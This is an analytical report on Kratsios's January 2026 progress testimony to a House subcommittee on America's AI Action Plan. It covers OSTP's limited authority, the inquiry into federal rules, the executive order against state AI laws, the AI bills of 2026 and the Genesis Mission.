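# Kratsios's January 2026 Progress Report to Congress on America's AI Action Plan

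## The AI Action Plan and the hearing of 14 January 2026

"Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" is the Trump administration's national strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). The White House published it on 23 July 2025. On 14 January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and one of the plan's three authors, reported on its progress to a House subcommittee. In his written testimony, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Kratsios (2026) said that in six months the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". He supported this with a short list of actions, including a public inquiry into burdensome federal rules, a research program called the Genesis Mission and a program to export American AI.

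Most of the plan is advice to federal agencies, and Kratsios's office has little power to make them follow it.

### Origin and structure of the plan

President Trump asked for the plan three days into his second term, in Executive Order 14179. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies; it cannot by itself change a statute. The order gave three officials 180 days to write an action plan that would "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). According to CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary from a Georgetown University research center, the officials were Kratsios, the AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The order also directed agencies to review what they had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Trump had revoked, and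 to undo any obstacles to the new policy.

Kratsios's office, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), then put out a request for information, a formal notice asking the public for comments before an agency decides what to do. Comments closed on 15 March 2025, and the White House (2025) announced that more than 10,000 had come in. The privacy professionals' association IAPP analyzed them in *AI in every home* and found that only about 755 came from companies, nonprofits, universities and other organizations. The rest came from individuals, nearly all of whom worried about AI companies training models on copyrighted work.

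The plan does not mention copyright. It also omits a national privacy law and rules for high-risk uses of AI, both of which many organizations had requested. CSET noted that it leaves out immigration too, which Google and many other respondents had stressed as a source of AI talent. The plan was much more responsive to requests for AI training, more electricity, data centers and research partnerships with industry. The figure of 10,000 comments is therefore good evidence of public interest, but rather weak evidence that the plan reflects what the public asked for.

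The plan has three pillars. The first, on innovation, is the longest, with 15 subsections on topics including deregulation, open-weight models (AI models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run), worker training and military adoption. The second, on infrastructure, covers permits for data centers, the electric grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. The third, on international diplomacy and security, covers the promotion of American AI abroad, controls to keep advanced chips from rivals, biosecurity, and the testing of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The White House counted more than 90 federal policy actions across the three pillars, Construction Dive reported.

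Some of those actions are much easier to check than others. The text archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommends that the government's AI testing center convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year, and anyone could check whether it did. Other items recommend that agencies "explore the need" for a new water permit, "consider developing" a guideline on fake evidence, or "stabilize the grid of today as much as possible". An administration could report nearly any activity as progress on these vaguer items.

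Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the plan's release, and each turned part of it into an instruction:

- *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* directs agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* created the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department promotes packages of American chips, cloud services, models and applications abroad.
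- *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* eases federal reviews for large data centers and the power supplies they need.

The orders bind agencies, within the limits of presidential power, but the plan does not. IAPP described it as an advisory document "without force of law". Agencies can choose whether to act on its other recommendations, unless a separate order or statute covers the same subject, as two April 2025 orders on AI education and skilled trades did.

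### What OSTP can make agencies do

Under the 1976 law that created OSTP, the director's primary function is to give advice within the Executive Office of the President, as the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2020) explains. The office is small, with an appropriation of $7.96 million for fiscal year 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)*. Its staff chair or co-chair most committees of the National Science and Technology Council, where agencies coordinate their research, but some experts told the Congressional Research Service that the council has too little authority over those agencies.

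The January 2025 order did not change this, because it left each agency's legal authority as it was and made its implementation subject to existing law and the money Congress provides. OSTP can therefore convene and press agencies, advise the president, and do the few jobs the plan assigned to it, such as running the inquiry into federal rules and publishing a new research strategy. It cannot issue a permit, award a training grant, license a chip export or cancel another department's contract.

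Kratsios described OSTP to the subcommittee as a "hub". His example, in the hearing record published by Lima-Strong (2026) in *Transcript*, was a drone on a farm, which concerns the aviation regulator, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Agriculture. OSTP brings them together. The limits of this role showed repeatedly during questioning, when Kratsios referred members to the Commerce Department on manufacturing programs and a canceled semiconductor institute, to the Office of Management and Budget on the meaning of "truthful" AI output, and to procurement officers on federal purchases of chatbots.

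Most of those referrals are reasonable, since the decisions belonged to other people, but one is harder to excuse. Rep. Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked what the AI Workforce Research Hub at the Labor Department would measure and when Congress would see its work. Kratsios said he was "not familiar with that particular program". The hub is one of the plan's recommended actions, and because he was coordinating the plan's milestones, he might have been expected to know whether it existed yet.

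OSTP's central role has also become less secure since then. By October 2026 Trump had set up a "super intelligence" task force, and Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, described its job as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions".

### The hearing

The Subcommittee on Research and Technology of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology held the hearing, with Kratsios as the only witness. The Senate had confirmed him as OSTP director in March 2025. In Trump's first term he had been the government's chief technology officer and then acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon. He had also worked as a technology investor in Silicon Valley.

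Four members gave opening statements. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, chairs the subcommittee, and Haley Stevens of Michigan is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, chairs the full committee. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat whose California district includes part of Silicon Valley, is its ranking member.

Committee staff wrote in the hearing charter, the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), that the hearing was meant to inform future legislation, in particular a renewal of the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. That law made OSTP coordinator of federal AI research and required the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The charter's five questions concerned which recommendations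 mattered most to the committee, what obstacles might arise, how OSTP was coordinating the agencies, and how Congress could help or add to the plan. None covered which of the 90-odd actions were complete, and no member asked about this at the hearing. Several members used their five minutes to seek support for their own bills. The hearing was a friendly setting for a progress report, though Democrats asked sharp questions on particular subjects.

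### What Kratsios reported

The written testimony is two pages long. It opens with the plan's three pillars, though Kratsios called the third "International Partnerships", without the word "security" that appears in that pillar's title in the plan. It then restates the plan as three priorities: "removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance, and exporting our technology", and lists the actions in that order.

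On innovation, Kratsios cited OSTP's late September 2025 request for information on regulatory reform and the Genesis Mission, the November 2025 program to speed up research by combining federal data, supercomputers and AI. He called the mission the largest federal scientific effort since the Apollo program.

In his testimony, Kratsios called the effort to clear red tape for AI construction "enormously successful" but gave no figures for permits, sites or megawatts. He was more enthusiastic about energy, citing the administration's commitment to nuclear power, including small modular reactors (compact plants that can be built in sections in a factory) and fusion research.

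On international partnerships, Kratsios reported that the United States was continuing to resist "global AI governance" at the United Nations, the G7 and the Asia-Pacific forum APEC, and to defend American companies against foreign regulation. He said a request for proposals for the export program would go to industry "soon", and the program would formally launch "in the coming months".

A closing passage on remaining work mentions small-business training and workforce development. It adds that more than 250 companies had signed the First Lady's Pledge to America's Youth and committed hundreds of millions of dollars to AI education.

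Much of what the administration had done on AI is missing from those two pages and came out only because members asked. Lima-Strong's transcript includes the following.

| Subject | Who asked | What Kratsios answered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 order against state AI laws | Obernolte (R) | Kratsios and Sacks would work with Congress on a national framework |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing center | Obernolte (R) | It should concentrate on standards |
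| Guardrails against misuse | Lofgren (D) | Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a law on intimate deepfakes, in May 2025 |
| Labor Department grants for AI skills | Rouzer (R) | Awards came to nearly $100 million |
| Tech Force, a program to recruit technologists into government | Subramanyam (D) | More than 35,000 people had expressed interest |
| Open-weight models | Biggs (R) | The National Science Foundation had funded research |
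| "Behind-the-meter" power, which a data center generates on its own site | McBride (D) | Federal regulators now allowed it |
| Test beds for trying out AI systems | Fong (R) | The National Science Foundation had funded a few and wanted more |
| Apprenticeships | Bonamici (D) | An executive order called for more than a million a year |
| Sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China | McCormick (R) | A new rule capped them at 50% of US volume |

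The prepared testimony thus omits two of the most disputed decisions of the period, the order on state laws and the rule on chips for China. The chip rule had come out that week, perhaps too late to include. The order on state laws was a month old, and Obernolte raised it in the first question of the day. The testimony also does not mention NIST or CAISI, although the plan relies on them throughout.

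### Output and delivery

An agency can complete the administrative work for an action long before anyone outside the agency notices a difference. Administrative output is a document or process that an agency issues, such as a notice, a call for proposals or a list of selected sites. Delivery is a result outside the agency, such as power reaching a data center, a signed contract or a newly trained worker.

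The National AI Research Resource, a National Science Foundation pilot that gives researchers and teachers access to computing power and data, illustrates both output and delivery. After the plan's release, the foundation announced an operations center for the pilot, in line with one of the plan's recommendations. That announcement is output, while the computing time that researchers use for their experiments is delivery. The pilot began in 2024, before the plan's release, so this delivery is not a result of the plan.

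Most of what Kratsios put in writing was output, or output still to come. The regulatory inquiry had produced a notice, Genesis rested on a signed order, and the export program did not yet have its request for proposals. The company pledges to pay for AI education fall between output and results, since they are commitments from outside government but don't show that students have learned anything. The Labor Department's grants also fall in between.

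When the plan came out, Kratsios expected agencies to carry out its policies within six to twelve months, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. That put the deadline between January and July 2026, so the hearing fell at the earliest point when results were due. On the evidence in the testimony, "execution" could reasonably mean that the work had started, but not yet much more.

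### How the two parties judged the plan

Republicans mostly praised the plan for resembling work that Congress had already done. In December 2024 a bipartisan House task force on AI, which Obernolte led with the California Democrat Ted Lieu, published a report with 66 findings and 89 recommendations. In his published opening statement, Obernolte argued that many of them "align with the AI Action Plan", citing computing power for researchers, AI education in schools and the evaluation of AI models. Babin made a similar case for the committee's own record.

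The House Science Committee's charter matches several of the plan's recommendations with bills that the committee had passed in 2024. This overlap shows agreement about what government should do, but it is little evidence of whether agencies were doing it. Congress had not made much progress either. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who also served on the task force, complained at the hearing that only one of the task force's many bipartisan proposals, the Take It Down Act, had become law.

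Democrats also liked the goals but criticized the administration for falling short of them. Stevens pointed to proposed cuts at NIST, which much of the plan depends on. McKenzie (2026), in *Kratsios Calls on Congress to Back Federal AI Strategy*, reported that Congress was instead on course to keep the agency's funding roughly level.

Lofgren (2026) made the broadest criticism. In the prepared statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan*, Lofgren called innovation, infrastructure and international security "goals that I certainly appreciate and support". But Lofgren told the hearing that the plan "only minimally addresses the risks of AI" and that the administration had not acted even on the risks it did mention, such as deepfakes. Lofgren then turned to the order against state AI laws and the government's purchases of shares in private companies.

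Whether "minimally" is fair depends on the risk. The plan covers national security fairly thoroughly. It recommends testing whether frontier models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and researching why AI systems behave as they do and how to keep them under control. Lofgren had the better case on harm to ordinary users. The plan's new recommendations on deepfakes deal with fake evidence in legal proceedings, and IAPP found that the plan contained no guardrails on high-risk uses and no new privacy protections.

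George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked how policymakers should prepare for AI systems that improve themselves and might become superintelligent. Kratsios favored federal funding for researchers working on the problem, and warned that trying to regulate "hypothetical harms" could do "more harm than good".

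## Federal rules under review and the order against state AI laws

The first action Kratsios cited was OSTP's September 2025 request for information on federal rules that hold back AI. No member asked him about it. Several wanted to discuss state law instead, especially Executive Order 14365, which Trump had signed a month before the hearing. The order began a campaign against state AI laws that the administration considers excessive.

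### The inquiry into federal rules

OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) came out on 26 September and gave the public until 27 October to reply. It followed the Action Plan's instruction for OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations hinder AI, and then to work with agencies on "appropriate action". The notice also covered statutes, guidance, forms and administrative procedures.

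OSTP reasoned that most federal rules predate modern AI and assume that a person is doing the work. They may require a human to explain each decision or supervise a process throughout, or treat a product as finished once a regulator has approved it. One of OSTP's examples was medicine, where the rules suit human clinicians and occasional device updates but fit poorly with a diagnostic tool that changes continuously. Transportation safety standards likewise assume a human driver or operator.

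The notice sorted the barriers into five kinds:

- **Regulatory mismatch.** A rule assumes human involvement, but the agency could still meet its goal through a waiver, an exemption or a pilot program.
- **Structural incompatibility.** The law leaves the agency no such room, for example because it requires a human decision-maker. Congress may have to amend it.
- **Lack of clarity.** Existing law probably covers an AI product, but no agency has explained how.
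- **Direct hindrance.** A rule targets AI itself. OSTP's example was guidance that stops federal employees from using AI on their work computers.
- **Organizational factors.** An agency has the flexibility it needs, but its staff do not know about it or do not use it.

OSTP then asked six questions. It wanted respondents to identify the exact rule, with a legal citation, and suggest changes that would preserve the rule's purpose. This was sensible, since an agency can act on a complaint about a specific section of the federal code. The notice was also more cautious than much of the administration's language about red tape. OSTP stated that the benefits of AI could not come through complete deregulation and that public trust depended on suitable rules.

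A post on the forum LessWrong, *White House OSTP AI deregulation public comment period ends* (2025), counted 243 comments shortly before the deadline. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025) reported "hundreds" four days after the deadline. OSTP had received far more comments before it wrote the Action Plan, but a request for legal citations was bound to attract mainly trade associations, think tanks and advocacy groups.

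Many respondents asked for changes outside the scope of the questions. According to Axios, groups including the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the R Street Institute (a center-right think tank) and the Consumer Technology Association wanted federal law to preempt, or displace, state AI laws. NetChoice, a technology trade group, wanted the administration to scrap the voluntary commitments that AI companies had made under Biden, which were not regulations. R Street and the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, disagreed about whether training a model on copyrighted work is fair use.

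Some replies were closer to what OSTP had asked for. The George Washington University (GW) Regulatory Studies Center (2025) described how Medicare's billing rules may discourage doctors from adopting AI tools that help with clinical decisions, and named an agency that could address the problem. Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber, strongly supported the Action Plan and praised OSTP for seeking the views of business.

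Critics objected to the focus of OSTP's inquiry. The privacy group EPIC (2025) called on the office to withdraw it and concentrate on harm to the public. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, worried that OSTP might treat civil rights laws as a "regulatory mismatch", and asked for independent audits of AI in areas such as housing, lending and employment. This worry has some basis in the notice, where OSTP listed explainable decisions and human review among the outdated assumptions. Someone refused a loan may depend on those requirements to find out why.

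There is little sign that the inquiry has changed any rule. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan by a Washington research institute, credited the request with starting the promised review. It named no rule that an agency had changed as a result by 27 August 2026, eleven months after the notice. Some delay is normal because OSTP relies on other agencies, which usually must publish a proposal and take comments before amending a regulation. An agency might also have fixed a problem without crediting OSTP. Kratsios presented the request to the subcommittee as part of an effort to relieve innovators of undue burdens, but the public evidence shows only that OSTP asked what those burdens were.

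### Regulation by sector

David Rouzer, a North Carolina Republican, asked Kratsios whether the lack of federal preemption was the main hurdle to innovation. Kratsios replied that it was "certainly up there", according to Lima-Strong's transcript, but he placed more emphasis on regulating AI by use. He said the Food and Drug Administration should continue to regulate medical diagnostics that use AI, and the Federal Aviation Administration should continue to regulate drones. He called the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI across the whole economy, a mistake that would lead to less innovation.

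This approach makes good use of existing regulators' expertise. A drone regulator already knows what happens when a drone fails, while a new AI agency would have to learn it. But the approach depends on adequate sector rules, and OSTP was reviewing those rules with the aim of loosening them. It also works less well for products that belong to no sector. For example, no single agency licenses a general-purpose chatbot, which can give medical, legal and romantic advice in one conversation.

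States have passed laws in that gap. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told the hearing that New York requires companies to disclose when a customer is talking to a chatbot. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* noted that California makes AI developers file information on catastrophic risks and their training data. If Congress overrode such laws and left AI to the sector regulators, it is not obvious which federal agency would handle these disclosures.

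### How Executive Order 14365 works

Trump signed the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. It gives three reasons for acting against state laws: fifty different regimes make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups; some states force companies to build "ideological bias" into their models; and some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

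The order acts against state AI laws through lawsuits, federal funding, federal agencies and a request to Congress. It cannot repeal a state law, and it does not require any state to stop enforcing one.

| Who must act | What the order requires | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force that does nothing except challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| Commerce Department | Publish an evaluation that identifies "onerous" state laws and refers some to the task force | 11 March 2026 |
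| Commerce Department | Issue a notice that denies certain broadband money to states with those laws | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission | Explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter "truthful outputs" | 11 March 2026 |
| Federal Communications Commission | Consider a federal reporting standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws |
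| All agencies | Decide whether to attach conditions about state AI laws to discretionary grants | None |
| Kratsios and Sacks | Recommend legislation for a single national framework | None |

The task force can argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. Commerce's evaluation is supposed to identify laws for the task force to challenge. At a minimum, Commerce must identify laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. It may also name state laws that encourage innovation.

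The broadband threat concerns the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program, which pays states to extend high-speed internet. States with onerous AI laws would lose "non-deployment funds", which are for purposes other than building networks. The administration says it freed this money by reforming the program. The clause on discretionary grants could apply much more widely because it covers grants from every department. A state that already has an offending law could stay eligible by signing an agreement not to enforce it while receiving the money.

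Kratsios and Sacks had the longest-term task, which was to propose a national framework that would preempt conflicting state laws. The order tells them to leave states free to legislate on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), on how state governments buy and use AI, and on unspecified "other topics."

Kratsios cited these exceptions twice at the hearing, to Obernolte and to Beyer, as evidence that the administration respected a role for states. But the exceptions limit only what Kratsios and Sacks may propose to Congress. The order does not prevent the task force from suing over a child safety law, or Commerce from calling one onerous.

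### The argument over fifty sets of rules

When Obernolte asked what the administration wanted from a national framework, Kratsios argued that "deep-pocketed" technology giants are best able to cope with a patchwork of laws. Scientific American's *The White House Wants an AI Fast Lane* quotes him as saying that making entrepreneurs "comply with 50 different sets of AI rules is actually anti-innovation". He said he did not think anyone on the committee supported that.

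Kratsios's argument is plausible because working out what a law requires costs a firm of ten people nearly as much as a firm of ten thousand, so a large number of different laws probably burdens the smallest companies most. But big companies have shown little support for having different laws in each state. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Axios in October 2025 that he was sorry an attempt in Congress to pause state AI laws had failed, and the Chamber of Commerce also wanted preemption. This does not refute Kratsios, since a large company can dislike state laws and still handle them better than its small rivals. It suggests, however, that preemption would also benefit large firms, perhaps more than small ones.

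Legislators can also protect small firms by requiring less of them. Obernolte later did this in his own bill, which bases its requirements on the developer's size.

Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, disagreed about who would benefit, calling the administration's policy "another handout to billionaire tech bros" and a new version of the moratorium on state AI laws that Congress had removed from its 2025 budget bill. Rivas said the new version would withhold "essential broadband funding" from states "at the whim of the Trump administration".

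The order suspends no state law, so "moratorium" is too strong a word for it. Rivas's description of the money also needs qualifying, because the broadband provision does not cover what a state spends on building its network. But the text supports Rivas fairly well on discretion. The order defines "onerous" only as conflicting with a policy of minimal burden, and it names only two kinds of law that Commerce must include, so a state could not easily tell in advance which laws would cost it money. Rivas yielded back without asking a question, and Kratsios did not respond.

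### Who decides, and by what authority

"I think this order is unconstitutional," Lofgren said. In an opening statement, Lofgren argued that the order lets the administration decide which state laws are too burdensome and where billions of dollars should go, when those decisions belong to Congress and the state legislatures.

Lofgren objected to stopping states from protecting people while Congress did nothing, but she said that California's governor had rightly vetoed one AI bill that went too far, with the support of the state's congressional delegation. She also pointed to opposition outside the Democratic Party. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, had said that an executive order could not preempt a state legislature, and a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general had written to congressional leaders in November 2025 to oppose hasty preemption.

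The order's funding conditions are legally more doubtful than its task force for challenging state AI laws. The Justice Department can already ask a court to strike down a state law, so a task force for that purpose raises little that is constitutionally new. But Congress sets the terms on which states receive federal grants, and if the broadband statute does not let Commerce withhold money over an AI law, the president cannot create that power by order. The drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, because the ban on funds applies only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". It is up to the courts to decide how much of the ban that phrase leaves in force.

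Kratsios never addressed the constitutional claim. Lofgren used the time to ask about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Obernolte praised Lofgren's points about preemption but asked only what the future framework should contain.

Beyer reminded Kratsios that the Senate had rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and asked what part of the Constitution let the director of OSTP "overrule laws enacted by state legislatures". Kratsios answered that this was not his responsibility, because the Commerce secretary would identify the laws "in consultation with me". When Beyer asked whether Kratsios would have a say in the criteria, Kratsios said the process was still "to be determined" and repeated that it "sits at Commerce".

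Kratsios was right about the text, but his answer understated his role. Under the order, he is one of four White House advisers whom Commerce must consult on its evaluation, and one of four whom the task force consults about which laws to challenge. He is also one of two people responsible for writing the legislative proposal. The Commerce evaluation was due in eight weeks, so Beyer could reasonably expect some idea of the criteria.

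The Senate vote is strong evidence that senators oppose a moratorium, but weaker evidence that they oppose preemption in general. Beyer accepted that once there was a meaningful national framework, Congress would not want "chaos at the state levels". He objected to restricting states before then, while Congress had passed so little legislation of its own. He offered to work with Kratsios on a federal framework, and Kratsios accepted.

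Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, asked about the order's least clear term, "truthful output". She asked what it means, on what legal basis the administration would determine the truth, and whether the term covers only generative AI or also a classifier that looks for breast cancer in a scan. Kratsios referred her three times to an Office of Management and Budget memo that tells agencies which language models to buy. But Foushee was asking about state laws, and about a judgment on which the order requires Commerce to consult Kratsios.

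The order's only example is a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which it says may force models to produce "false results" so that they do not treat protected groups differently. What counts as a false result is fairly clear when a chatbot is asked about a historical fact, but much less clear when software ranks job applicants. A ranking is a prediction or a preference, and an employer can change it without stating anything untrue. If the Federal Trade Commission counted such changes as false results, it could treat many anti-discrimination rules for AI as requirements to deceive.

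### Separate lanes and Utah's sandbox

Obernolte took a position between the administration's and the Democrats'. He said nobody believes that states should have no role in regulating AI, but there should be "a federal lane" and "a state lane". He said Congress should go first and define what counts as interstate commerce, where only federal rules would apply. Outside those limits, states could be "the laboratories of democracy that they are".

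He took the order to support his view that the president cannot do this alone, because it asks for legislation. That is true of the legislative proposal, but the order also directs the administration to act against state laws "until such a national standard exists". In practice, then, the lawsuits and funding threats come before Congress has divided authority between the federal government and the states. That division would also be hard to make, because nearly every AI product crosses state lines, and federal control of all interstate commerce would leave states very little to regulate.

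Roll Call reported that Kratsios gave few details in reply. He did not specify what the national standard would cover or when the proposal would be ready.

Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican, asked how the federal government could work with states that already had good policies, and whether a federal moratorium would get in the way. Utah has a state office for AI and a regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test products under relaxed rules. Kratsios replied that sandboxes were what "we would love more states to be doing, not less of" (the transcript prints this reply under Obernolte's name).

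Early in 2026 the White House declared itself "categorically opposed" to Utah's proposed Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, according to Transformer's *The White House’s risky war on the Utah AI bill*. It was the first such intervention since the December order. The bill's Republican sponsor had presented it as a child safety measure, and AI companies did not seem particularly worried by it. The White House had welcomed state policies that loosened rules, but it fought this bill, which added a fairly light requirement in the first area that the order tells Kratsios and Sacks to leave to the states.

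### What the order led to in 2026

The Justice Department created the AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, according to the Wilson Center. Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* that the department filed in August in support of xAI's challenge to a Minnesota ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. A federal judge was considering at the time whether to block the law.

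The Minnesota case is in tension with Kratsios's answer to Lofgren on sexualized deepfakes, in which he cited the Take It Down Act as proof that the administration would accept guardrails. Seven months later, the Justice Department sided with the maker of Grok against a state law targeting the same kind of abuse. A lawyer could defend both positions, since a state law may have a good aim and still be badly drafted or conflict with federal law. But the case shows that the administration's legal campaign extended beyond rules about bias or paperwork.

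Colorado later repealed or revised the law that the order gives as its only example, and sources differ on which. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal singled out the law although Colorado had already repealed it. Djuric (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence legislative efforts increase across the US*, wrote that the law's key provisions had been revised.

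There is less evidence about the order's effect on funding. The Wilson Center described the order as linking the review of state laws to federal grants, and mentioned no state that had lost funds by late August. Its account is only a few sentences long, so this is weak evidence that none had. Even if no state loses funds, legislators may drop a bill to protect a grant, and such cases would be difficult to count.

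In March 2026, two months after the hearing, the administration published the result of Kratsios and Sacks's assignment, the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. According to the Wilson Center's summary, the administration asked Congress to protect children, address data centers' effects on local communities, prevent censorship, strengthen the workforce, and expand both sandboxes and data suitable for AI. It also asked for a national standard that would preempt some state AI laws. States would keep specified powers, including those over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services.

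The framework largely followed the exceptions in the order, and states would influence data centers mainly through zoning. Kratsios can fairly say that he kept a promise, since the framework gave Obernolte an answer in outline. However, it was a request that only Congress could turn into law.

By autumn the administration had become divided over whether it wanted an AI law at all. Charles (2026), in *Attorney General Todd Blanche Rejects New AI Laws*, reported in September that Blanche opposed new legislation because he considered existing rules sufficient. "We don't need it," he said. That month a bipartisan group of 26 state attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development immediately, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). In November the Justice Department, which already had a task force to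 challenge state AI laws, formed a second one. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, described its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

### Federal legislation by December 2026

Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that "dozens" of AI bills were before the two chambers by mid-September. Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

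As part of his efforts on preemption, Obernolte promised at the hearing to produce a Great American AI Act, which would, among other things, put CAISI into law. A bipartisan group released it as a discussion draft on 4 June, covering frontier models, cybersecurity, research and the workforce. Transformer doubted its chances from the start in *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, among its backers. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would chiefly require transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, under uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. This was close to the federal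 role he had described in January.

The bipartisan effort in the House did not last. By early December, Trahan had a revised FRONTIER Act without Obernolte's formal support, though she said the two were still talking. In the Senate, Republican leader John Thune and Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar were reportedly working on a separate bill. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) wrote in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that the Senate effort seemed far from a deal.

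Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, identified three serious proposals for frontier AI as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan (D) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
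| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Binding standards, liability for a model's unintended actions, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues called this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". States could set stricter rules than Washington's but not more lenient ones. The December 2025 order sought nearly the opposite, a national standard that "must forbid" conflicting state laws. The bills are closer to the view that Beyer, now a sponsor of the strongest of them, had put to Kratsios.

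The proposals also depart from regulation by sector, because all of them regulate frontier models regardless of use. By then, the administration was doing the same. In June Trump had signed an order for voluntary evaluations of frontier models. According to Hashim and colleagues, Schiff's licensing scheme would in effect formalize what the administration was already doing by December. The White House had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Kratsios's preference for leaving AI to agencies such as the FDA and the FAA may still make sense for diagnostics and drones, but it no longer described federal policy on the most capable models.

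It was unclear whether any of the three bills would pass. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect 18 months after enactment, which Hashim and colleagues considered far too slow for the technology. Democrats won control of Congress in the November elections. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced, and the administration will need Democratic votes for any preemption it still wants.

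## The Genesis Mission for AI in science

The Genesis Mission was the second action on Kratsios's January list and the one he praised most. He told the subcommittee that it was the main addition to the administration's AI agenda since the Action Plan. Trump launched it with Executive Order 14363 on 24 November 2025, four months after the plan. The administration wants to use the vast amount of scientific data that the federal government has paid for over the decades to train AI models that can suggest hypotheses, plan experiments and eventually run some of them.

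### What the order requires

The order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025) requires the energy secretary to build an "American Science and Security Platform", which is more a set of shared resources than a single machine.

The data would come from federal collections, open scientific databases, companies' private datasets, and simulations on the Energy Department's computers. Different agencies hold much of it in different formats, so the department has to standardize it and record where it came from. Privacy, classification and intellectual property laws still apply.

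The department can draw on its 17 national laboratories for computing power. Babin said at the January hearing that they house three of the world's fastest supercomputers: Frontier, Aurora and El Capitan. The order adds secure cloud computing. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, who leads Genesis, called for "a new generation of AI supercomputers" to complement the existing machines, according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026).

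The department would use the data and computers to produce foundation models for particular sciences, which are large models that researchers can adapt to many tasks within a field. It would also provide AI agents, programs that carry out several steps of a research task on their own. The last component is automated laboratories, where an AI system chooses the next experiment and robots perform it. For these laboratories, the order sets a deadline only for reviewing which federal facilities can already work this way.

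| Deadline | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Energy Department | List at least 20 scientific challenges for Genesis |
| 30 days after receiving the list | Kratsios | Review it and coordinate a longer one with other agencies |
| 22 February 2026 | Energy Department | Identify available computing, storage and networks |
| 24 March 2026 | Energy Department | Choose the first data and models, and plan how to add more datasets |
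| 22 July 2026 | Energy Department | Review robotic laboratories and production facilities |
| 21 August 2026 | Energy Department | "Seek to demonstrate" a first working platform on at least one challenge |
| 24 November 2026, then yearly | Energy Department | Report to the president on the platform and its results |

The August demonstration is the most informative of these because it would test whether the parts work together. But the order only requires the department to "seek" it, and only if the department has the money. The annual report goes to the president through Kratsios and the budget director, and the order does not require anyone to publish it or send it to Congress.

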